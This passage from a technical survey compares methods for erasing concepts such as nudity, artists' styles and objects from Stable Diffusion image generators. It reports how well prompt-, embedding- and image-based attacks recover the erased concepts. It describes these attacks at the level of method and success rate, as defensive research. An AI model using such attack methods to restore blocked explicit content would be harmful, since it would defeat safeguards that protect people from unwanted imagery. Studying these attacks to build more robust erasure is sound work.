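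To retain the generator's other knowledge, AEGIS penalises the distance between the new weights and the original ones, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert_2^2$. It doesn't use retention prompts, because a few hundred prompts can't represent everything a generator knows, and some of them may teach the erased concept again. When an erasure update would move the weights further from the originals, AEGIS removes part of that movement. It removes little at the start of training, so that erasure can take effect, and more later.

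The comparison below covers nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The columns give success rates for three attacks that use prompts.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 87.94% | 73.24% | 69.72% |
| Receler | 65.49% | 64.79% | 20.42% |
| AdvUnlearn, U-Net version | 80.14% | 64.79% | 59.86% |
| AEGIS | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% |

Li and colleagues ran every method on the U-Net, which puts AdvUnlearn at a disadvantage. Its usual text-encoder version had an attack success rate of 21.13% under UnlearnDiffAtk in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so AEGIS still leads, but by much less than the table suggests. Without its new target, AEGIS's rate under the same attack was 52%, so most of its gain comes from that target. AEGIS's FID was 17.43, close to the original model's 16.7.

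Some of the figures that the AEGIS paper reports for other methods need checking. In the results for Van Gogh's style, Receler has exactly the same rates as ESD under two attacks, and two other pairs of methods also match on both. A copying error seems more likely than three chance matches. AEGIS was less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 27% of the time and P4D 36%. Li and colleagues suggest that the newer model's different text encoder and training data make concepts harder to separate.

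### Aligning prompts instead of searching for attacks

*TEA* (Text Encoder Alignment, August 2026) is adversarial because it trains the text encoder against a second network, the discriminator, not because it searches for attacks. A language model writes 50 explicit prompts and five harmless counterparts for each, which keep the scene but remove the nudity. The discriminator learns to tell the two groups apart by their embeddings, while the text encoder learns to make the groups indistinguishable. Another loss term keeps the embeddings of the harmless prompts close to their original values.

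The reasoning rests on a bound:

$$R_{\text{concept}} \le R_{\text{anchor}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}} .$$

$R_{\text{concept}}$ and $R_{\text{anchor}}$ are the probabilities that the model draws the concept from an explicit prompt and from a harmless one. The last term measures how well the best available classifier separates the two kinds of prompt. If the classifier labels 60% of the explicit prompts as explicit, but also 55% of the harmless ones, the term is 5 percentage points, so the explicit prompts can produce nudity at most 5 points more often than the harmless ones.

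The bound covers only prompts like those in the two groups. An attacker's input may resemble neither, so TEA's robustness to attacks has to be measured experimentally. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, three collections of attack prompts succeeded an average of 1.14% of the time against TEA and 1.38% against AdvUnlearn. That difference is too small to matter, but TEA had a better CLIP score (30.72 compared with 29.17, both multiplied by 100) and trained in five seconds.

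TEA also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer and adds another kind of text encoder. TEA lowered the average on this model from 43% to 7%, while the two other methods tested left it at about 25%. The CLIP score fell from 32.25 to 31.13. The method's developers leave open whether further training could bring the concept back.

### Robustness without adversarial training

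BARRIER (May 2026), which has no adversarial part, starts from the idea that developers erase concepts too cautiously because a strong edit damages everything else. If they could limit that damage, they could erase more forcefully.

Miksa and colleagues record the activations, the numbers inside a chosen layer, while the model processes pictures of the concept. These activations define a region where training may change the layer's response freely. The layer's response should stay the same in the protected regions on either side.

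The protection uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose that one activation lies between 2 and 4 in a protected region, and training increases its weight by 0.1. The layer's output then changes by at least 0.2 and at most 0.4. Training penalises both limits, which pushes the whole range towards zero. For any activations $z$ in the region, the change satisfies

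$$\lVert \Delta W z\rVert_2^2 \le \lVert \ell\rVert_2^2 + \lVert u\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights and $\ell$ and $u$ list the lowest and highest possible changes in each output. The right-hand side is also the penalty, so reducing it during training tightens the guarantee. The erasure itself is simple. The model learns to respond to a prompt for a nude person as it would to a prompt for a clothed one.

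In the STEREO set-up, BARRIER produced nudity for 3.15% of plain prompts, the same as ESD. The three attacks that raised ESD's rate to 43%, 36% and 86% raised BARRIER's to 38%, 17% and 14%. The largest improvement was against the embedding-level attack, which uses numerical inputs instead of ordinary text. A method can evidently become more robust without being trained on attacks, although these results don't show which part of BARRIER is responsible.

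The guarantee concerns preservation in the chosen layers, and Miksa and colleagues say it doesn't show that the concept is gone. It doesn't guarantee unchanged pictures either. BARRIER's FID of 16.61 was the worst in the comparison, against 14.13 for the original model. Miksa and colleagues argue that FID reacts to any shift in overall appearance, and BARRIER did have a higher CLIP score than AdvUnlearn.

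### Does protection carry over to other attacks?

A model trained against one kind of adversarial search may remain vulnerable to another. AdvUnlearn's results support this. Zhang and colleagues also ran an embedding-level attack, which succeeded much more often than the prompt-level attack for every concept.

| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk (prompts) | Embedding-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21% | 39% |
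| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

In the STEREO set-up, the same kind of attack succeeded against AdvUnlearn 66.31% of the time for nudity. Zhang and colleagues are not surprised by their own result, because there are many more embeddings than prompts. The weakness matters less for a hosted service that accepts only text.

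AdvUnlearn's protection carries over well to text-based attacks other than the one used in its training. P4D, which uses the same attack loss as that training, succeeded 19.72% of the time. UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses a different loss, succeeded only slightly more often, at 21.13%. Two other text-based attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time.

The way an evaluation uses an attack can matter as much as the choice of attack. In *TEA*'s tests, a fixed collection of P4D prompts succeeded against AdvUnlearn 1.10% of the time, compared with the 19.72% that Zhang and colleagues measured. The two papers use different detector settings and prompts, but the gap is probably mainly due to Zhang and colleagues running the attack against AdvUnlearn itself. A low success rate on a fixed list shows that old prompts no longer work, but a patient attacker would write new ones.

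Leaving the search out of training doesn't solve the problem either. BARRIER held up much better than AdvUnlearn against the embedding-level attack, but in the STEREO set-up UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against BARRIER 38% of the time, compared with 3% for AdvUnlearn. A developer therefore has to know what access an attacker will have before choosing between them. STEREO, from Srivatsan and colleagues, first collects inputs that expose weak points by alternating between erasing the concept and attacking the erased model. It then uses those inputs to erase the concept once from the original model.

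## STEREO: searching for weak points, then erasing once

STEREO stands for "Search Thoroughly Enough, Robustly Erase Once" and does not refer to stereotype benchmarks. Srivatsan and colleagues presented the method in June 2025 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

Like AdvUnlearn, STEREO alternates between searching and erasing. Every erasure changes the model a little more, so a thorough search tends to make its harmless pictures worse. AdvUnlearn's developers release the resulting model, while Srivatsan and colleagues discard it and keep the list of inputs that the search produced.

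### Stage one: the search

1. The program erases the concept from the current model with a loss similar to ESD's.
2. It freezes the model and searches for an embedding that makes the model draw the concept again. The search uses textual inversion, a technique that people normally use to teach a generator a new word from example pictures. The examples here are pictures of the concept that the original model made before any erasure.
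3. It adds the embedding to a list and goes back to step 1, where it now erases that embedding too.

Srivatsan and colleagues run two rounds. The final list holds the concept's name and the two embeddings that the search found.

AdvUnlearn searches among inputs close to the concept's name, while textual inversion can find an embedding that resembles no word. Srivatsan and colleagues tried erasing a list of synonyms for "church" instead of searching, but an embedding-level attack still made the model generate churches again.

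### Stage two: a single erasure

The second stage returns to the original model. It needs a training target that moves the model away from everything on the list without ruining other pictures. As in ESD, a frozen copy of the original model supplies the target. If $d(p)$ is the direction of an input $p$, meaning the change that it makes to the frozen copy's noise prediction, the target in simplified form is

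$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) + s\left[d(a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d(p_i)\right].$$

The inputs $p_1,\dots,p_K$ come from the list, $a$ is an anchor prompt, and the strength $s$ is 1 in the published version. The full formula also splits each direction into two parts and rescales one of them. At each training step, the program picks a random input from the list and trains the model to produce this target for it. Averaging over the list keeps the subtraction from overpowering the anchor.

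The anchor prompts name the unwanted concept, which seems odd for something that is supposed to protect harmless content. To erase "parachute", for example, a developer can use the anchor "parachute in the sky". Suppose that the directions simply add up, so that the anchor's direction is $d_{\text{parachute}} + d_{\text{sky}}$, and that the list contains only the word "parachute". Then

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) + d_{\text{parachute}} + d_{\text{sky}} - d_{\text{parachute}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) + d_{\text{sky}} .$$

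The model learns to generate a picture of the sky when prompted for a parachute. ESD's target would only subtract the parachute. Real directions don't add exactly, so the subtraction may leave some of the parachute or remove some of the sky.

A single anchor would tie the concept to one background, so Srivatsan and colleagues had GPT-4 write 200 sentences that place it in different settings. The program uses a random one at each step. For Van Gogh, the anchors include titles of his paintings. Subtracting his style from "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh" should leave ordinary sunflowers.

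STEREO's two stages together took 42 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card, about as long as ESD. RACE took 113 minutes and a fast variant of AdvUnlearn took 147. RECE, which calculates its new weights directly, finished in under half a minute.

### Results for nudity

The main test reuses the 95 I2P prompts from the comparison of plain erasure methods and runs them with and without attacks. Ring-A-Bell is the only one of the three attacks that doesn't need the model's weights. The embedding-level attack comes from the 2023 paper *Circumventing Concept Erasure*. The first four columns give the percentage of pictures that NudeNet flagged, and the CLIP scores are multiplied by 100.

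| Method | Plain prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Embedding-level attack | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 74.73 | 90.27 | 90.52 | 94.73 | 14.13 | 31.33 |
| ESD | 3.15 | 43.15 | 35.79 | 86.31 | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| RECE | 4.21 | 53.08 | 9.47 | 46.31 | 14.90 | 30.94 |
| RACE | 3.15 | 30.68 | 11.57 | 83.15 | 20.28 | 28.57 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 66.31 | 15.84 | 29.27 |
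| STEREO | 1.05 | 4.21 | 2.10 | 4.21 | 15.70 | 30.23 |

Under the embedding-level attack, AdvUnlearn's model produced nudity for 63 of the 95 prompts and STEREO's for 4. Sampling error can't explain that gap, since the true rate could plausibly lie between 1% and 10% for STEREO and between 56% and 75% for AdvUnlearn. RACE barely improved on ESD against this attack, despite being trained against altered embeddings.

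STEREO and AdvUnlearn differ by only one or two pictures on the two attacks that use prompts, so STEREO's advantage matters mainly when the attacker has the model's weights.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the test. Zhang and colleagues reported that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against their own method, AdvUnlearn, 21% of the time, while Srivatsan and colleagues reported 3%. They counted only four of NudeNet's labels, for exposed genitals, anuses and female breasts, and a wider definition of nudity would give higher rates.

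The STEREO paper also uses the full set of I2P prompts and counts every exposed body part that NudeNet detects, including feet, bellies and armpits. STEREO's total was 9, compared with 743 for the original model and 123 for ESD. The number of exposed feet fell from 63 to 0. Since bare feet aren't nudity, STEREO may have made the model less likely to draw people at all, or at least uncovered skin of any kind. Either change would lower the count, just as precisely erasing nudity would.

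### Results for a painter's style and a fish

Srivatsan and colleagues used the embedding-level attack to generate 500 pictures per model for Van Gogh's style and the tench, a freshwater fish. The attack counted as a success only if a classifier gave the erased concept as its most likely label.

| Method | Van Gogh: attack success | FID | CLIP | Tench: attack success | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
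| No erasure | 68.0% | 14.13 | 31.33 | 97.2% | 14.13 | 31.33 |
| RECE | 55.2% | 14.22 | 31.34 | 93.6% | 13.77 | 31.05 |
| RACE | 95.6% | 15.94 | 30.66 | 92.6% | 17.84 | 29.05 |
| AdvUnlearn | 51.8% | 14.45 | 31.03 | 91.0% | 14.70 | 30.93 |
| STEREO | 17.0% | 16.19 | 30.76 | 9.78% | 16.49 | 30.57 |

The clearest result in the study is for the tench, where the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against every method except STEREO, almost completely undoing those erasures. When the attacker used UnlearnDiffAtk instead, the success rate against STEREO was zero for both concepts, and against AdvUnlearn it was 4% for Van Gogh and 2% for the tench.

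The result for Van Gogh is less impressive. Plain ESD, which appears only in the paper's supplementary results, scored 28.0%, much better than AdvUnlearn and not far behind STEREO. The attack also worked better on RACE's model than on the unerased one, which is hard to explain by how much of the style each model had kept. The quality of the embedding the attacker finds probably matters too. The study describes one learned embedding per erased model, so 500 pictures come from one attack repeated with different random noise, and a second search for an embedding might do better or worse.

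STEREO raised the FID by about 2 points and lowered the CLIP score by 0.81, averaged over erasing nudity, Van Gogh's style and the tench (a fish). AdvUnlearn did less damage when erasing Van Gogh's style and the tench. Karthik Nandakumar, one of STEREO's developers, thinks these measures miss subtle changes. In MBZUAI's *A two-stage approach for making AI image generators safer* (2025), he gives the example of a model that still draws temples after churches have been erased, but draws them differently.

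### Why both stages are needed

Srivatsan and colleagues tested simpler versions of the method on nudity. Two of these versions take the inputs found in stage one and erase them from the original model, using an older loss from either ESD or Ablating Concepts.

| Version | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Embedding-level attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one, after its first erasure | 30.52% | 71.57% | 89.47% | 13.37 |
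| Stage one, at the end | 0.00% | 0.00% | 54.73% | 50.32 |
| Found inputs with ESD's loss | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.78% | 38.06 |
| Found inputs with the Ablating Concepts loss | 1.05% | 10.52% | 86.31% | 19.85 |
| STEREO | 1.05% | 2.10% | 4.21% | 15.70 |

By the end of stage one, no prompt produced nudity, but the FID had risen from 14 to 50 and the embedding-level attack still succeeded more than half the time. Repeated erasure had ruined the model without making it safe. (The original version of this table lists STEREO's FID as 15.07, but the paper's other tables have 15.70, so two digits have probably changed places.)

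Returning to the original model gave low attack rates and good pictures only when the loss both pushed away from the listed inputs and pulled towards an anchor. ESD's loss, which only pushes, gave poor pictures, with an FID of 38. The Ablating Concepts loss only pulls, and it left the model almost as vulnerable as plain ESD.

Stage two also depends on the search. When the list held only the word "nudity", the embedding-level attack succeeded 46.31% of the time. Adding one embedding found by the search reduced this to 8.42%, and adding a second reduced it to 4.21%. The FID rose from 11.58 to 13.09 and then to 15.70. The first two values are better than the unerased model's, and erasing a concept is unlikely to improve a generator, so small differences in FID shouldn't count for much.

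Surprisingly, the anchors affected robustness even more than image quality. The attack succeeded 41.05% of the time with one anchor (FID 17.28), 32.63% with 5, 17.89% with 100 and 4.21% with 200. Srivatsan and colleagues explain that varied backgrounds help the model separate the concept from everything around it. Going from 100 to 200 anchors made such a large difference that a developer who writes fewer or less varied anchors could end up with a much less robust model.

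These experiments and the main comparison use the same kind of test on the same concept, so some of STEREO's lead may come from settings that happen to suit that test.

### How far the evidence goes

STEREO's most striking results are for the attack that most resembles its own training. Its stage-one search and the embedding-level attack both use textual inversion, although Srivatsan and colleagues used separate example pictures for training and testing, which rules out simple memorisation. Miksa and colleagues, whose method BARRIER does not train on attacks, expect low attack success rates from methods optimised against the attacks in the test.

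That objection is weaker for UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell, which STEREO didn't use in training. STEREO did well against both, which makes sense if its search among arbitrary embeddings already covers most of what a search among prompts can find.

An independent test supports the result. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) erased ten objects and three styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then tried to recover them.

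| Method | Recovered with textual inversion | Recovered with UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 16.6% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% |

This extends the finding to more concepts, though textual inversion is again the main attack. STEREO's model also became much worse at drawing unrelated concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), which covers horses and four other concepts, found severe damage of the same kind after erasing horses.

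*UnHype* (2026) and the BARRIER paper both list the same values for STEREO's nudity results as the original study, to the second decimal place, so their figures may not be independent evidence. *UnHype* proposes another erasure method, which scores 0.00% under UnlearnDiffAtk and 1.05% under Ring-A-Bell. These rates are slightly lower than STEREO's, but the comparison leaves out the embedding-level attack, which defeats most robust methods.

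Srivatsan and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and did not try attacks that fine-tune the erased model. They erased one concept at a time and acknowledge that STEREO may struggle to erase several. Nandakumar told MBZUAI that broad concepts such as violence and hate speech are harder to erase than a parachute or a church. A public image generator would need protection from many such concepts at once.

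### Why a few inputs can cover a concept

Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, investigated why a list of only two found embeddings can work, when it seems far too short to represent every possible attack. They used textual inversion on an unerased model to collect many embeddings for the same concept. Erasing one of them also erased the others, whose cosine similarity to it was between 0.6 and 1. A new search on the erased model then found embeddings that revived the concept, and their similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4.

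Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a concept occupies a subspace, a region spanned by several directions, instead of a single point. To measure how much of a new embedding $x$ the earlier ones cover, they put the earlier embeddings into the columns of a matrix $S$ and calculated

$$\cos(x, Px), \qquad P = S(S^{\top}S)^{-1}S^{\top}.$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the part of $x$ that a combination of the earlier embeddings can reproduce. The value ranges from 0, when they reproduce none of $x$, to 1, when they reproduce all of it. After three rounds, the average for later embeddings exceeded 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues then ran STEREO's second stage on lists of two and three embeddings. The embedding-level attack succeeded 85.32% of the time with two and 3.21% with three.

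The explanation is plausible but incomplete. In a further experiment, one embedding had a similarity above 0.6 to all three on the list. Erasing it also erased the other three, yet the model remained open to new attacks. The 0.6 threshold therefore seems to predict which known embeddings an erasure will cover, but not whether an attacker can find another. The number of embeddings needed also varies, since a single found embedding reduced attack success for nudity to about 8% in STEREO's own tests.

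### SuMa and the price in image quality

Nguyen and colleagues built on this idea with an erasure method called SuMa (Subspace Mapping). It targets narrow concepts such as a celebrity or a cartoon character, which have many close neighbours that the model should keep. It collects embeddings in much the same way as STEREO but replaces the concept instead of pushing the model away from it.

The replacement comes from the search itself. Early in a search for Grumpy Cat, the embedding represents only a general cat, and the details appear later. SuMa saves an early embedding and a final one from each round. It then trains the cross-attention layers so that the final embeddings give outputs within the subspace of the early ones. For one layer with weight matrix $W$, the main loss is

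$$\sum_j \lVert Wu_j - P_V Wu_j\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $u_j$ is a final embedding after it has passed through the text encoder, and $P_V$ projects onto the subspace of the early embeddings' outputs. The loss is zero when the layer treats Grumpy Cat as some combination of general cats. A second term keeps the early embeddings' outputs where they were, and the Ablating Concepts loss handles the rest of the erasure.

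The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unerased model's FID was 17.0.

| Erased concepts | Embedding-level attack: AdvUnlearn | STEREO | SuMa | FID: STEREO | SuMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog breed, garbage truck, golf ball | 76% | 5% | 12% | 27.3 | 18.3 |
| Van Gogh's style | 83% | 0% | 5% | 28.0 | 17.2 |
| Three celebrities | 77% | 2% | 9% | 26.3 | 17.9 |
| Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse, R2-D2 | 95% | 3% | 17% | 27.0 | 22.3 |

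SuMa comes close to STEREO's robustness and does much less harm to ordinary pictures. Nguyen and colleagues call its robustness "on par" with STEREO's, which is a little generous. They treat any attack that succeeds less than 20% of the time as defeated, and attacks on SuMa still produce the three characters about 17% of the time, just below that limit.

The high attack success rates against AdvUnlearn support the higher of two conflicting sets of estimates. Zhang and colleagues had found that an embedding-level attack succeeded against it only 24% to 48% of the time for styles and objects, far less often than in STEREO's tests.

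It is less clear how much STEREO harms image quality. Nguyen and colleagues found that it raised the FID by 9 to 11 points, while Srivatsan and colleagues found an increase of about 2. Nguyen and colleagues used their own implementation, which seems to erase more aggressively than the original. For Van Gogh, it reduced the embedding-level attack's success rate to 0%, compared with 17% for the original, and raised the FID about five times as much. Their comparison therefore probably overstates both STEREO's robustness and its harm to image quality. But Lu and colleagues' finding about unrelated concepts suggests that the harm is real.

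SuMa can't replace STEREO for nudity. The early embeddings in a search for nudity already depict nudity, so none of them can serve as a harmless target to map it to. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using DUO (Direct Unlearning Optimization) instead, which trains the model to prefer an edited, clothed version of a picture to the original. In their tests, the embedding-level attack succeeded against DUO 7% of the time for nudity, with an FID of 17.56, but 65% to 92% of the time for narrow concepts. They also erased nudity and a narrow concept from the same model by applying SuMa and then DUO.

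Another attempt to limit the damage comes from Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, who note that robust methods often suppress neighbouring concepts, such as tow trucks when the target is garbage trucks. Their method, PARSE, also searches for reviving embeddings with textual inversion, but it checks each one before erasing it. If $v$ is the embedding's value in the cross-attention layers, the program calculates

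$$r = (I - RR^{\top})(I - EE^{\top})v .$$

The columns of $E$ are the directions already erased, and those of $R$ are the directions to keep. The remainder $r$ is the part of $v$ that belongs to neither. If $r$ is large enough relative to $v$, PARSE erases the direction of $r$ too. Otherwise, PARSE leaves the model unchanged, so an input that revives the concept mainly through directions shared with harmless content could still work.

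## What remains of an erased concept, and what erasure damages

A low attack success rate means the attacks tested usually failed. The erased model may still draw the concept when someone tries another method, and it may have become worse at drawing things that ordinary users want.

### Looking past the prompt

The noise predictor takes two inputs, the prompt's embedding and the half-finished picture. The attacks described so far all change the embedding, but an audit can use the picture instead. In one 2024 design, the auditor takes a picture of the concept, partly covers it with noise and has the erased model finish it with an empty prompt. If the concept reappears, the auditor concludes that the network can still generate it.

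*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this audit to methods meant to resist adversarial prompts. A classifier scored each finished picture from 0 to 1 by how confidently it recognised the erased concept. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion XL. AVCE is the researchers' own method, and the attack column gives the range across three prompt attacks.

| Method | Ten erased objects: recognised with plain prompts | Ten erased objects: audit score | Nudity: attack success | Nudity: audit score |
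|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 87% | not reported | 97–98% | not reported |
| ESD | 78% | 0.85 | 81–89% | 0.87 |
| AdvUnlearn | 69% | 0.69 | 66–79% | 0.72 |
| STEREO | 72% | 0.62 | 65–77% | 0.65 |
| AVCE | 8% | 0.18 | 12–15% | 0.21 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that robust methods hide a concept instead of removing it. These results support that only weakly, because the robust methods had hardly erased anything from this model. After STEREO, it still drew the ten objects for 72% of plain prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 provides better evidence, though for only one erased object, a golf ball. The robust methods did block the attack prompts on that model, but the audit still brought the golf ball back.

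The audit also lacks a baseline. A half-hidden picture already contains some of the golf ball's outline, so a model never trained on golf balls might restore part of the ball. Without a score for such a model, it is hard to tell how much of a score of 0.6 reflects what remains of the concept after erasure. Deng and colleagues also report a second score, but they describe it inconsistently. It measures how closely the finished picture resembles the original picture of the concept, yet they treat a high value as a sign of erasure.

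### Defences built around text

*VisualErase* provides cleaner evidence, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It tested erased models with six attacks that use prompts or embeddings, and with TINA+, a probe that uses images instead of text.

| Erased concept | STEREO, six text-based attacks | STEREO, TINA+ | No erasure, TINA+ | VisualErase, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 0–4% | 46% | 76% | 0% |
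| Taylor Swift's face | 0% | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Nudity | 0–1% | 47.5% | 42.4% | 0% |

STEREO resisted text-based attacks but not image-based ones. For nudity, the probe succeeded about as often on STEREO's model as on the original. AdvUnlearn did no better, with the probe succeeding 68% of the time for Van Gogh's style and 45% for nudity.

Deng and colleagues attribute such failures to the part of the network that developers edit, the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. These matrices hold only 2.2% of the U-Net's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3% in the XL version. Editing them can cut the link between a word and a picture but leave the rest of the network able to draw the picture. The explanation fits AdvUnlearn well, since its usual version trains the text encoder and doesn't change the U-Net. It fits STEREO less well, since that method also trains other layers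 when it erases nudity or objects.

The training objective probably matters at least as much. ESD and STEREO train the model's response to particular text inputs and don't directly train what it does without a prompt. VisualErase trains both. For each picture that shows the concept, its developers make an edited copy without it, for example by adding clothes to a nude figure. Let $z$ be the latent image of the original and $z'$ that of the edited copy. Training adds noise $\epsilon$ to the original in the usual way and asks the model to predict a different noise:

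$$z_t = a_t z + b_t\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - a_t z'}{b_t} .$$

The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the mixture of picture and noise at timestep $t$. Removing the target noise from $z_t$ leaves the edited copy, so the model learns to denoise a half-noised nude into a clothed figure. It learns this both with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt. A retention term keeps its predictions for the edited copies close to the original model's.

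The researchers then left out parts of this procedure when erasing Van Gogh's style.

| Training | TINA+ success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 66% | 16.0 |
| Empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, with the retention term | 0% | 14.7 |

Training with the empty prompt closed the visual route, and the retention term repaired most of the damage to ordinary pictures. But TINA+ still succeeded 46% of the time when the full procedure could change only the keys and values in cross-attention. Restricting changes to the self-attention layers stopped TINA+ completely, though one prompt attack succeeded in 3 of 50 cases. A developer therefore has to deal with both the visual route and prompt attacks.

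VisualErase's perfect scores deserve some caution. Several of the same researchers developed TINA+, and VisualErase is trained to redirect generation without a prompt, which gives it an obvious advantage against a probe that uses none. STEREO's results against embedding-level attacks raise the same doubt, because those attacks resemble its training. The finding that STEREO leaves the concept recoverable is more secure, because both TINA+ and the audit found the concept, and STEREO was designed with neither in mind.

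Hidden knowledge makes little difference to an ordinary user who only types prompts. It matters more when an attacker has the model's weights, or when a service also edits uploaded pictures, because editing tools often start from a partly noised picture, as the audit does. It may also make it easier for an erased concept to return when someone fine-tunes the model.

### Training with the audit in view

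AVCE brings a check of this kind into the erasure itself.

1. For each concept, the program runs ten searches for embeddings that revive it but lie far from its name. It combines the successful ones into a single weak point $c^\star$.
2. It edits the cross-attention layers with a formula similar to UCE's, so that the weak point gives roughly the response of an empty prompt. A second formula shrinks the self-attention layers' response to visual features of the concept.
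3. It fine-tunes the two kinds of layers in turn for 500 rounds. A retention term protects the response to neutral prompts.

The check comes in the third step. While the program trains the self-attention layers, it temporarily restores the original cross-attention weights, so that the old link between the word and the picture works again. If $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the noise prediction of this partly restored model and $c$ is the concept's name, the main loss is

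$$\lVert \hat{\epsilon}(z_t,t,c) - \hat{\epsilon}(z_t,t)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert \hat{\epsilon}(z_t,t,c^\star) - \hat{\epsilon}(z_t,t)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. The loss is small only if neither the name nor the weak point changes the prediction, even when the text pathway is restored. The self-attention layers therefore can't depend on the edited cross-attention to suppress the concept.

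The loss is related to the audit but not identical, because it compares predictions with and without text, while the audit uses no text. AVCE's low audit scores are therefore not just a repeat of its training. Deng and colleagues didn't test the three steps separately, so it is unclear which produced the scores. They also acknowledge that they didn't try fine-tuning or attacks adapted to AVCE.

### What happens to related concepts

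Researchers usually check for damage by computing FID and CLIP scores on images generated from thousands of photo captions. Few of those captions mention anything close to the erased concept, so a model made to forget horses could also lose the ability to draw donkeys with hardly any change in either score.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark for this damage, EraseBench. People checked that existing generators could draw each of its more than 100 concepts. Each test erases one concept and then asks for related ones, such as tigers and cheetahs after erasing "cat", or pictures in the style of Cézanne after erasing Van Gogh. Other tests erase one member of a narrow group, such as the goldfish among guppies and koi, or one half of a familiar pair, such as the sun in "sun and moon". The researchers used at least ten prompts per concept and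 ten pictures per prompt, all from versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used CLIP to judge whether each picture showed the right thing.

The first two columns of figures come from the tests on objects, and lower is better there. In the last three, higher is better.

| Method | Erased object still recognised | Its synonyms still recognised | Similar objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
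|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE preserved related concepts best but removed the least of the target. The losses were largest for artists, where AdvUnlearn cut recognition of similar painters from 69% to 27%. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, erasing Van Gogh's style with AdvUnlearn barely changed the FID. These results can both hold because FID doesn't measure whether a picture requested in Cézanne's style resembles his work. In the narrow groups, recognition of the remaining members fell from 92% to 67% with MACE, 60% with AdvUnlearn and 37% with Receler.

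Some of this damage may come from the set-up, because Amara and colleagues used an empty prompt wherever a method needed an anchor concept. Replacing "cat" with "animal" might do less harm to tigers. The results for painters are also uncertain, because CLIP recognised only 69% of the similar artists before any erasure.

EraseBench also includes explicit content. A combined score takes the harmonic mean of how well a method removes the target, removes its synonyms and keeps related concepts. Across three relations (similar objects, narrow groups and pairs), AdvUnlearn scored 58 to 71 on explicit concepts, compared with 70 to 74 in the benchmark's main results. Receler also scored lower on explicit concepts. The problem therefore isn't confined to cats and painters, though UCE scored higher on explicit concepts in two of the three comparisons.

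### The entanglement argument

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) offers a reason for these losses. When a generator processes prompts for horses, the activations in a given layer fall within some region of the space of possible activations. Prompts for donkeys produce a region that partly overlaps with it. An edit that changes what happens in the horse region then changes some of the donkey region too. The paper defines the entanglement of a concept $u$ as the share of its region that other concepts also occupy:

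$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\left(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c'\neq u} R_{c'}\right)}{\text{vol}(R_u)} .$$

$R_u$ is the region of the concept, slightly enlarged, and the $R_{c'}$ are the regions of all other concepts. A value of 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap. Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so the researchers ran 50 prompts per concept and recorded one layer's activations halfway through denoising. They calculated the fraction of the target's activations that were as close to a neighbour's activation as the target's activations typically are to each other. This was 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

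The theorem concerns the average distance $D$ by which an erasure shifts the activations of other concepts. If $q$ is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the erased concept, then

$$D \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-q}{L} .$$

The constant $L$ comes from the first of three assumptions.

- **Smoothness:** shifting an activation by some distance changes the probability of drawing the concept by at most $L$ times that distance.
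- **Minimum shift:** a successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some fixed amount.
- **Sampling:** prompts for other concepts land in the overlap at least a share $\kappa$ of the time.

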